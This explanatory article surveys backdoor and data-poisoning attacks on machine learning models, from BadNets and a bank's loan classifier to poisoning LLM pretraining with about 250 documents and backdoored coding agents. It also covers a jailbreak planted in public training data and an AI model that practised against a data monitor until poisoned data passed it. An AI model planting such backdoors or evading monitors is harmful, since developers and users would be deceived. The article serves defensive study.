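# What Attackers and Defenders Know in Backdoor Attacks on Machine Learning Models

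## Backdoors, the two sides and the three stages

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its users expect. A trigger may be a small patch in the corner of an image, an odd phrase in a text or a circumstance such as a date. The target behaviour is the response the attacker wants when the trigger appears. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), traces the first such attack on deep neural networks to BadNets, which Gu and colleagues presented in 2017. In BadNets, the attacker stamps a small patch on some of the images in a training set, relabels them with a class of the attacker's choosing, and releases the set. A classifier trained on it sorts ordinary images correctly but puts any image with the patch into the chosen class.

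The attacker knows the trigger, while the defender often does not know whether one exists. The defender here is anyone who trains, buys or runs a model and wants it free of backdoors. People usually call this an asymmetry of information, which is accurate, but the term covers several differences that do not always occur together. For example, a defender can know less than the attacker despite having far more of the evidence, and an attacker who knows every parameter in a model can still have no idea what will happen to it later.

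### The bank and its loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that wants a classifier to decide whether to approve loans, based on each customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank hires a company, Snoogle, to train it. Snoogle's classifier judges ordinary applications well, but it also approves any application altered in a way only Snoogle knows, for instance in the last digits of the amount. Snoogle can then sell the alteration to customers. The bank tests the classifier on applications it held back, but the test doesn't reveal the backdoor because a random sample of real applications will almost never contain the right digits.

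Snoogle is the supplier and the bank is the recipient. The altered digits are the trigger, and approval is the target behaviour. Two figures describe how well the attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour occurs. If the classifier decides 94 of 100 ordinary applications correctly, and approves 99 of 100 hopeless ones once Snoogle has altered them, its clean accuracy is 94 per cent and its attack success rate is 99 per cent.

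The bank can measure only the first of these figures, because the second requires triggered inputs. Researchers can measure and publish attack success rates because they plant the backdoors themselves and so know the trigger. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) acknowledges that one of the diagnostic measures it uses also needs the trigger, so nobody could deploy it as a defence.

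Goldwasser and colleagues also give a formal definition, and it is worth having because it separates the trigger from the secret behind it. A backdoor, for them, is a pair of algorithms. The first, *Backdoor*, trains a classifier *h* and returns it together with a secret key *bk*. The second, *Activate*, takes any input *x* from a stated set and the key, and returns a new input *x′* such that

‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ γ and *h*(*x′*) = −*h*(*x*),

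where the two possible decisions are −1 and 1, and γ limits how far the altered input may lie from the original. The key is what Snoogle keeps in its safe. The trigger is what the key produces for a given application, and it may differ from one application to the next. With a fixed patch, as in BadNets, the two are the same thing, and anyone who sees one triggered image can copy it.

In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker chooses both the trigger and the behaviour at training time. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* contrasts this with a model that covertly serves a person or state and decides when and how to act. Such a model is a borderline case for the definition above. It may have no fixed trigger, and much of what follows would not apply to it.

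### Three stages and three attackers

An attacker has to act twice. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) calls the two acts injection, when the attacker compromises the model, and activation, when a triggered input reaches it. In the bank's case, the model is handed over between the two acts, which gives three stages: training, deployment, and inference. Deployment here means the handover and any checks the recipient makes before use, and inference means the model answering one input after another. Some authors use "deployment" for everything after training, but the narrower sense is more useful here because a bank inspecting a finished classifier has quite different evidence from a bank looking at a single application.

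The attacker's role matters as much as the stage of the attack. The first kind of attacker is a contributor of training data, who adds or changes records that another party will train on. This is called data poisoning. In the threat model of *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the contributor can change the data freely but can see nothing else, such as the model's architecture or the loss function that guides its training. Contributors to large public sources know even less. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that these contributors cannot control whether their records survive filtering or enter the training run at all. Data poisoning can still work under these conditions. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that the developers of the language model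 DeepSeek R1 used for training. Users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

A supplier such as Snoogle is in a much better position. It knows the training data, the procedure and the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine what the model computes. The recipient may know none of this for certain. Even a bank that sends its own records for training never learns which ones the supplier used, as *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) observes. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) adds that customers who outsource training usually do so because they lack expertise or computing power, which they would also need to examine the resulting model. A supplier also doesn't have to show anyone the trigger before using it, whereas a contributor of data usually has to include it in the records that the defender receives.

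The remaining attacker is an insider who can write to the weights, either an employee or someone using a stolen account. Changing the weights directly bypasses any check on the data and, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), may leave no clear trace in the training set. An insider may also know the organisation's filters and the gaps in its monitoring. The organisation, however, can compare the model with its own records. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude tampering with weights fairly easy to catch, because it makes the model's error jump relative to the saved copies that developers routinely keep. But their examples are weights set to zero or altered with noise, which damage the model, and a backdoor that preserves clean accuracy would not cause that jump. To detect someone swapping in a whole compromised model, they recommend checksums, which are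 short codes computed from a file that change if the file does. Checksums seem the stronger protection, provided the model was sound when someone recorded the code.

The table sets out the usual position of each attacker and of the defender on the other side.

| | Training | Deployment | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contributor of data** | Knows the planted records, the trigger and the target behaviour; usually not the architecture, the filters or the other records | Often cannot see the finished model, or can only query it | Knows the trigger; may be able to submit inputs |
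| **Defender: the trainer** | Holds all the records and controls the run; does not know whether any record is poisoned | Has the weights and a full history of the run | Sees every input and output; does not know which input carries a trigger |
| **Supplier** | Knows the data, the procedure, the weights and the key | Knows what it delivered; does not know how the recipient will test or alter it | Knows the trigger; sees the queries only if it hosts the model |
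| **Defender: the recipient** | Sees little or nothing; may have supplied data without being able to confirm its use | Has the weights, or only the outputs; can test on its own data | Sees inputs and outputs; can process inputs before the model receives them |
| **Insider with write access** | May know the filters, the logs and the saved copies; knows exactly what changed | Knows which copy carries the change; may not control which copy goes into use | Knows the trigger; need not see any queries |
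| **Defender: the organisation** | Holds data, logs and saved copies; does not know that anyone has interfered | Can compare the weights with a recorded checksum | Sees inputs and outputs; controls what the model may do |

Li and colleagues similarly compare users who take their data, their training platform or their finished model from a third party. They find that the attacker's powers grow in that order while the defender's shrink. An attacker who supplies the model can therefore also use attacks that need only control of the data, and a defender who trained the model can also use defences that need only the finished model. The insider does not fit this ordering, because both sides can have nearly complete access to the same machines and differ in that only the attacker knows of the change.

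### Knowledge, access, control and order of moves

The table mixes four things that people often group under the word "asymmetry". Knowledge is what a party has learned, such as the trigger or the fact that one exists. Access is which of the records, weights and outputs it can examine. Control is what it can change. The order of moves determines who must choose before seeing the other side's choice.

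In the bank's case, all four seem to favour Snoogle, which is probably why they are easy to confuse. They differ in two less comfortable cases.

A bank might train its own classifier on records bought from a broker, some of them poisoned. It has almost complete access and control, since it can read or delete any record and train as many models as it likes. Yet *PSBD* (2024), which proposes a method for this situation, lists the knowledge such a defender still lacks: whether the data contain poisoned examples, what share is poisoned, what the trigger looks like, which label it leads to, and which class the altered examples came from.

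Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without some assumption about what natural data look like, no procedure can in general separate a planted trigger from a feature that was already in the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged, so they were still correct. A classifier trained on the altered dataset leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. They then showed that an attacker doesn't need to alter the training data at all. Adding a small tennis ball to another picture can push a classifier trained on the original ImageNet towards the label "tennis ball".

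The tennis ball is the more troubling example. With the hats, the defender doesn't know that someone planted them on purpose. With the tennis ball, nobody planted anything, and a defender who knew the full history of the data set would still have a classifier that a stranger could manipulate. So part of what looks like missing knowledge is the lack of a distinction between a backdoor and an ordinary flaw the model learned.

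Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumptions they rely on. Some rely on poisoned examples being separable from clean ones in the network's internal layers. Others rely on the trigger being small, or on poisoned examples not improving accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can choose an attack that violates it. Another group of defences assumes that the features a model needs are common enough in the clean data to outweigh anything the attacker can add. This assumption yields guarantees, but only against a limited number of poisoned examples, because many useful features are rare. Khaddaj and colleagues propose treating the strongest feature in the data as the suspected trigger. They define a feature's strength as how much one more example with the feature changes the model's output on such examples. If another feature were stronger, it would make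 a better trigger, so there would be no reason to flag the weaker one first. Because the method measures only a feature's influence, it cannot tell whether someone planted the feature deliberately.

Snoogle is in the opposite position after the sale. It wrote the weights and holds the key, so it knows the classifier as well as anyone could, but it does not know what the bank will do next. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which studies attackers who alter the published weights of language models, assumes that the attacker never sees the victim's queries or the model's answers. Whether a harmful request from the model has any effect then depends on what the receiving system permits the model to do. The bank might train the classifier a little further, or add random noise to the figures in each application and average the decisions. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this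 averaging cancels any trigger whose alteration is much smaller than the noise, though it also reduces accuracy somewhat. They add that a supplier who knows the size of the noise beforehand can prepare for it.

Because of that last condition, the order of moves also matters. The backdoor may survive if Snoogle learns the bank's noise setting before building the classifier, but if the bank chooses the setting afterwards, Snoogle has to guess it. Snoogle's knowledge of the weights is the same in both cases. Moving last gives the bank, as defender, an advantage, although Snoogle or its customers still get to submit the triggered application. The advantage also depends on the bank holding the model. If Snoogle keeps the classifier on its own servers and the bank only sends queries, the bank cannot alter the weights, and Snoogle can see the queries.

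### The NIST list

The most widely usable catalogue of attackers' powers comes from the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, list six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems, the family to which the loan classifier belongs:

- training data control, the power to insert or modify training examples;
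- model control, the power to change the model's parameters;
- testing data control, the power to alter inputs when the model is in use;
- label limit, which is really a restriction: the attacker cannot choose the labels of the poisoned examples;
- source code control, the power to change the learning algorithm's code, including its random number generator or the libraries it draws on;
- query access, the power to submit inputs and read the predictions.

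For generative systems, such as chatbots, they list four attacker capabilities: training data control, query access, model control, and resource control, which means changing documents or web pages that the model reads while it works.

A data contributor has the first capability in the list, sometimes under the label limit. Snoogle has model control and source code control, and an insider may have either. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data, although they accept that an attacker can also plant a backdoor through the source code. The need for both fits the loan classifier, where somebody has to alter an application. It fits less well when the trigger is a circumstance, as with Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical coding assistant that writes exploitable bugs only when it detects signs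 of an American software project. The victims supply that trigger through their normal work, so the attacker doesn't need to control the inputs.

In the NIST scheme, attacker knowledge is a separate dimension with three levels. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may at most be able to send it queries. In a grey-box attack, which falls in between, the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

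The terms "black-box" and "white-box" describe the attacker above, but in the theory of undetectable backdoors they describe the defender, a reversal that Goldwasser and colleagues point out in a footnote. A backdoor is "black-box undetectable" if a defender who can only query the model cannot find it. It is "white-box undetectable" if even a defender with the complete description of the model cannot find it, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In both cases, the supplier who planted the backdoor built the whole model and has full access to it, so a reader who applied the NIST usage would mistake a black-box undetectable backdoor for the work of an attacker who knew little or nothing about the model.

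Papers also use "white-box" and "black-box" in other ways. Li and colleagues call a poisoning attack white-box if the attacker knows the training set. *PSBD* places its method in a "black-box context" although its defender has full control of training, evidently because the attacker cannot see the training process. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, applies the terms to attacker and defender at once. None of these uses is wrong, but readers learn very little from a phrase like "a white-box setting" unless they know whose view it describes.

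### What each side may keep secret

Security researchers routinely assume that each side knows a good deal about the other. The habit comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtains the whole system except the key. Methods leak, people publish them, and an opponent can often work them out. A key is small and easy to replace, so it makes sense to rely on keeping only the key secret.

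Under this rule, a claim that a backdoor is undetectable must hold even if the defender knows the general method of attack. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) states this as a game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to give the defender a clean classifier or a backdoored one. The defender sees all the parameters, knows the data distribution and the attack algorithm, and must say which classifier it received. The attacker may hide only the trigger, the target class and the random choices made while planting the backdoor. If the defender can do no better than guess, the backdoor remains undetectable even after the attack algorithm is published.

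A defender, by contrast, should assume an adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in use and plans for it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* grants that an attacker with complete knowledge is not always realistic, but defends the assumption as a worst case that is especially useful for testing defences. That seems right, though a contributor who cannot tell whether a record will reach the training run is unlikely to know the trainer's defence in detail. A method that stops such a person has some value, but this does not show that it would stop a better-informed attacker.

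Researchers follow the rule unevenly. Abad and colleagues found that researchers considered an adaptive attacker for about 58 per cent of the defences reviewed, roughly 55 per cent at AI conferences and 67 per cent at security conferences. (Their introduction says that such tests almost never happen, which is hard to reconcile with their own count.) The meaning of "adaptive" also varies. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, the adaptive attacker knows that the defence exists. Goldwasser and colleagues worry about a supplier who knows how much noise the bank will add. A defence could easily hold against the first attacker and fail against the second.

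## Training: who sees the data and who sees the training run

A data contributor has to choose the poisoned examples early, usually without seeing the other data, the filters, the training settings or the architecture. The trainer sees all of these and acts later, but nothing in the data marks the poisoned examples. Despite the trainer's advantages, the attack may still succeed because very few poisoned examples need to get through.

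### How few examples are enough

Researchers used to measure poisoning mainly as a share of the training data. Studies of pretraining, the first phase, in which a language model learns from a vast body of text, assumed the attacker controlled a fixed proportion of that text, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need an unrealistic amount of text to poison a very large model.

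*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that view by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of one), and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They trained a model on every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned model was meant to produce meaningless text after a fixed trigger string and write normally otherwise.

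They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant that the text was visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size at the end of training.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter phase when developers adapt a pretrained model using selected examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate. They found the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

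Planting 250 documents was enough to backdoor both the 600-million-parameter model and the 13-billion-parameter model. The documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the smaller model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the larger model's. If the attacker had needed the same share for both, the larger model would have required about 5,400 documents. As corpora grow, the attacker's work stays the same while the number of places to put a document increases. The attacker doesn't even need to know how large the corpus is, so a large part of what the contributor cannot see matters little.

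Poisoned documents are harder for the trainer to find in a larger corpus. If clean and poisoned documents are the same length on average, about one document in 29,000 carries the trigger in the smaller corpus and about one in 620,000 in the larger. Someone who reads 10,000 documents at random has roughly a 30 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one in the smaller corpus and less than a 2 per cent chance in the larger, and would still have to recognise it.

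How far this extends is less certain. Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are small compared with current frontier models. Their pretraining backdoors were also simple, making models produce gibberish or switch from English to German, and they leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more examples. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, so post-training might have weakened it further. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since found that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, although their main experiments used about 240 times as much poisoned text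 as those 250 documents contained.

### Screening data without knowing the trigger

Pretraining corpora are too large to read by hand, so trainers rely on automatic filters. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good a filter would have to be for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents to get through, they must submit 25,000 when the filter catches 99 per cent of them and 250,000 when it catches 99.9 per cent. Banerjee and Aarne put the second figure at 287 million tokens, assuming 1,150 tokens per document. At the average of 1,680 that Souly and colleagues report, it would be 420 million. Both totals are less than 0.0005 per cent of the corpus.

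Banerjee and Aarne take this as a sign that even extraordinarily accurate filters are not enough. The calculation could also support a more hopeful reading, since a filter that raises the number of documents needed from 250 to 250,000 would put the attack beyond many individuals. But the calculation favours the filter in two ways. It assumes that the filter never rejects clean text, whereas a filter that wrongly discarded one clean document in a hundred would throw away about a trillion tokens. It also assumes that each poisoned document passes or fails independently, whereas documents written to the same design will probably pass or fail together. A filter that catches 99.9 per cent of known poison might catch none of a new kind. The calculation also favours the attacker in one way, by assuming that 250 documents would still suffice in a corpus nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly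 and colleagues tested.

The filter's details are among the few things the trainer knows and the contributor does not. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping them secret, because an attacker who has the filter can test data against it. They also recommend dividing the work among teams so that no single insider understands the whole pipeline. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI model allowed to practise against a training-data monitor eventually produced data that passed the monitor and still made a small research model misaligned. Most contributors to public data cannot practise against the filter in this way. The trainer can test the filter by planting samples it knows to be malicious, but that measures performance only on kinds of poison the trainer has already thought of.

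A defender who does not know the trigger has to filter the data by looking for some side effect of poisoning. In labelled data, an obvious side effect is a feature that appears too often with a single label. If nearly every loan record with certain last digits is labelled "approve", the bank has reason to look at those records. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a filter of this kind, which removes words closely tied to one label, and notes that it works only for text classification. A chatbot's training data have no fixed set of labels that a word could be tied to. The method also requires the trigger to recur in a countable form.

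Other methods monitor the training run itself. A trigger is often easier to learn than the real task, so the model's error on poisoned examples tends to fall early. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes a two-stage method called Anti-Backdoor Learning, which sets aside examples with unusually low early error and later trains the model to unlearn them. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* starts from the same observation but adds a small side branch to the network, which learns the easy association and which the trainer then removes. Both methods rely on the backdoor being easier to learn than the clean data, but some clean examples are easy too, and the side branch has more difficulty capturing a complex trigger.

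A trainer with enough computing power can also measure the effect of examples by training models without them. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of a set of small images to estimate the strength of one trigger, a red square on 1 per cent of the images. Their detection method uses an approximation that takes less computation, and the full measurement is infeasible for a large language model. Such an experiment requires control of training, and a contributor could not run it on data they cannot see.

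The screen in *SCR* (2026) needs a few labelled examples that the trainer knows to be clean. A bank might have such examples in loans that its own officers decided. For text from the open web, it is harder to say what would count as known to be clean. Other methods look for outliers in the network's internal layers, and still others repair every image with a generative model instead of deciding which ones to discard. Repair assumes that restoration will remove the trigger, which it probably would for a stray patch of pixels but not for a hat worn by a cat.

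Influence methods estimate which training examples contributed most to a given behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a study of how false facts in training data can misalign a model, points out that these methods need a known behaviour to trace, and before fine-tuning there isn't one. Banerjee and Aarne suggest searching for the sources of particular behaviours a developer fears, such as writing insecure code, since the list of catastrophic ones may be short. The trainer would then search using a guess at the target behaviour instead of the trigger. Even a correct guess may not be enough, and they cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned data got past defenders who knew exactly what the attack was meant to do.

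### When clean data strengthens the poison

Filtering examples one by one, or testing a purchased batch before adding it to the rest, is reliable only if data that are harmless on their own stay harmless in a mixture. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which mixing poisoned data with clean examples made the poisoned data more harmful, even though it diluted them.

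Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through training data with no visible connection to that trait. They instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting lists contained only integers. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German, regardless of the user's name. When they added to the training data 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered 72 per cent of questions from "Michael" in German, and none from users with other names or no name.

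More training does not explain the change. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as were used for the largest mixture, still produced no German answers. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4 per cent of answers. In a training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers was zero when the data were all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent were poisoned.

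Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned lists, two features always occur together: the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael. Either could account for the trait. Fine-tuning favours small changes to the original model, and attributing German to the task takes a smaller change, because the task fills most of the text while the name is a single word. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so no German appears. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. If *P* is the number of poisoned examples and *N* the number of clean ones, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

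*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*)).

The term *a* is the resistance to attributing the trait to the task, and *c* is the much larger resistance to attributing it to the trigger. The term *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76. If the added examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 0.03.

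The experiments roughly agree with the formula. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate of German answers back to zero. But the formula cannot account for another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learning the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data.

The effect also appears outside number lists. Clarke and colleagues trained the two language models on 600 requests from "Michael", answered with obsolete bird names. At most 10 per cent of the models' later answers to Michael took on a nineteenth-century persona. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other people and current bird names, the figure rose to 71.9 per cent for Qwen and 77.3 per cent for Gemma, although an AI model judged the answers and the researchers found it lenient.

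A third experiment used examples of a model gaming its grading, each under an instruction that openly asked for this. Developers use such instructions, called inoculation prompts, to keep a model from behaving badly when the instruction is absent. Under the instruction, the untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time, a model trained only on the poisoned examples 6.7 per cent, and a model trained on a mixture with 20 per cent poison 15.7 per cent. Under an ordinary instruction, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. This effect is much smaller than the others, but it is the most awkward for developers because they added the trigger themselves as a precaution.

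To poison an image classifier, the researchers put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. Trained without clean pictures of those digits, the classifier labelled 9.8 per cent of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean pictures raised this to 60.5 per cent. But the classifier almost always labelled patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, with or without the clean pictures. So in this case the poison alone planted a backdoor, and the clean data extended it to digits the researchers had not poisoned.

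Despite the apparent conflict, these results may be compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data hardly mattered, because Souly and colleagues always included some clean data. In their fine-tuning experiments on harmful requests, every poisoned example had a clean counterpart that paired a similar request, without the trigger, with a refusal, so the data already contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. Pretraining corpora are also full of ordinary text without the trigger. The conditions still differ considerably, since Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and only small models.

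A batch of data can pass a fair test and still do harm later. A company that buys fine-tuning data might train a trial model on the purchase alone, find nothing, and then mix the purchase with its own similar, clean examples. Testing the whole mixture, which only the trainer can see, would be better, but that comes close to training the model before checking the data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing whatever identifies the source of each example, such as a template or tag, before mixing data from several places. They haven't tested this as a defence, but one of their checks gives it some support. Removing the names from all the examples reduced the German answers to zero in all nine settings they tried. A trainer could do this without knowing which feature was the trigger, provided the trigger was among the features it removed.

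### When someone else does the training

If the bank hires Snoogle again instead of training its own classifier, Snoogle sees the training run and the bank does not. Snoogle has the records, the error on each example throughout training, and every intermediate copy of the model. It can also check that the backdoor works before delivery, which a contributor to somebody else's data may never be able to do, and it doesn't need to limit the number of poisoned examples. The bank receives only the finished classifier, so it cannot look for records that the model learned suspiciously fast, or leave out a doubtful batch and train again.

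An outside auditor may also be unable to examine the poisoned data. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers cases where the attacker deleted it and cases where the developer of an open model never released the training data. Examining the finished model's behaviour is a poor substitute because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft notes in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

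The bank could ask Snoogle for records of the training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers log the source and date of each item of data, every change to it, and the model that generated any synthetic example. A complete history of the run, with a snapshot at each step, would probably take too much storage. Such records are useful inside an organisation that trusts the people who keep them, especially when somebody has to find the source of a bad behaviour. They are less useful to the bank, because Snoogle writes them. Even proof that Snoogle ran the agreed training algorithm would not rule out a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that a supplier can plant one through the algorithm's random choices.

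Many developers are both trainers and recipients. They download a model someone else trained and then fine-tune it, perhaps on data a third party collected. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's machine, are a current example. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead such agents to execute an attacker's code.

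The team building the agent can find out much more about a dataset it downloads than about a checkpoint. If the dataset is poisoned, the team is in the trainer's position. It can run every screen described above, and if it later becomes suspicious, it can drop the dataset and train again. If the checkpoint is poisoned, the team is in the bank's position for everything that happened before the download. It may screen its own fine-tuning data perfectly and still release an agent with a backdoor. Further training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors, since Microsoft cites work by the AI company Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to do so. A checksum would confirm that the team received the file the publisher meant to send, but it would not help if the publisher planted the backdoor or built on a model that already had one.

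## Whether the attacker must see the architecture or internal layers

An attacker who contributes training data does not need to see the model. Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents for models of four sizes, and nothing in the documents was specific to any of the models. Training creates the backdoor by adjusting the weights until the trigger predicts the target behaviour, so the attacker does not need to know where in the network that association forms.

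A supplier such as Snoogle chose the architecture and can read every internal layer, meaning the intermediate stages of the network. Anyone running the weights can record the numerical states of these layers, called activations. It is an open question whether this access lets a supplier build a better backdoor than poisoned data alone would.

Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through an interface. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the fine-tuning on its own machines, and the customer sees only inputs and outputs. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, without seeing its architecture or weights. Unlike a contributor to a public corpus, the customer chooses all the fine-tuning examples and can check afterwards that the trigger works. A customer who offers the tuned model to other people is supplying a model whose weights they have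 never seen. However, the provider receives every poisoned example and can screen them all.

### Levels of knowledge and substitute models

Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison of attackers with full, partial and minimal knowledge in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*. An attacker with full knowledge has the training data and the details of the model. One with partial knowledge has either the data or the architecture. One with minimal knowledge has neither, and knows only roughly what the model does and what kind of data it was trained on.

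An attacker who doesn't have the victim's model can train or download a substitute that does a similar task. A plain patch like the one in BadNets doesn't require a substitute. But if the trigger has to be faint, or the attacker can add only a few training examples, a substitute helps the attacker measure how readily networks respond to the trigger.

Poisoned data prepared on one architecture can work on another partly because networks trained on similar images tend to learn similar features and similar boundaries between classes. Liao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single small alteration, computed for one network, also caused errors in others. The attacker's substitute model doesn't have to be an accurate copy of the victim's model, because the victim trains on the poisoned examples. Even if the trigger moves an image only part of the way towards the target class, this training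 can teach the victim's model to assign images with the trigger to that class.

Liao and colleagues tested this on German traffic signs, using a trigger computed with a model. They updated an existing classifier with batches of 128 images and added ten poisoned images to each batch. The attack success rate varied little with the attacker's knowledge. It was 96.0 per cent with full knowledge, 95.2 per cent when the attacker knew only the model, 93.1 per cent with minimal knowledge, and 91.5 per cent when the attacker knew only the data.

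Access to the training data mattered much more when Liao and colleagues used a fixed pattern as the trigger and trained the classifier from scratch. With 10,000 poisoned images, the attack's success rate was 88.2 per cent when the images came from the actual training set and 50.9 per cent when they came from a separate, smaller collection. Liao and colleagues suggest that the smaller collection had too little variety, so the network memorised the poisoned images instead of learning the pattern.

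### A newer comparison with far fewer poisoned images

Those attacks needed thousands of images, but in *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only 0.01 per cent of the training data, or five of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They also used CIFAR-100, which has more classes, and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Their attackers could add data but could not alter the training run.

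The white-box attacker had the victim's architecture and data from the same source as the victim's. The grey-box attacker had similar data but a different architecture. Feng and colleagues describe the black-box attacker as knowing neither the victim's data nor its task, but they mention only mismatched architectures when describing the experiments, so it is unclear how different the data were.

The attacks targeted three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG13-BN), which scan an image with small filters, and three transformer-based networks (ViT, SimpleViT and CCT), which relate different parts of an image to one another. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates, in per cent, across the three networks of each type, separately for mislabelled and correctly labelled poison.

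| Victim's network | Attacker's knowledge | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | White-box | 94.3–99.9 | 99.3–100 | 98.9–99.9 |
| Convolutional | Grey-box | 96.2–100 | 99.4–100 | 99.8–100 |
| Convolutional | Black-box | 99.0–100 | 99.8–100 | 100 |
| Transformer-based | White-box | 93.8–99.9 | 99.4–100 | 99.9–100 |
| Transformer-based | Grey-box | 90.2–97.4 | 90.3–96.7 | 93.8–99.8 |
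| Transformer-based | Black-box | 88.1–96.6 | 87.4–96.3 | 90.7–99.6 |

Not knowing the architecture did not weaken the attack on convolutional networks. The black-box attacker even did slightly better than the white-box one, which suggests that knowledge of the architecture did not limit the attack. It did matter against transformers, because the grey-box and black-box attackers used ResNet-34, a convolutional network, as their substitute. The average success rate against transformers fell from 99.1 per cent for the white-box attacker to 94.6 per cent for the grey-box attacker and 93.3 per cent for the black-box attacker, which is still high enough to make the attack serious. Not knowing the architecture accounts for 4.5 of the 5.8 percentage points lost.

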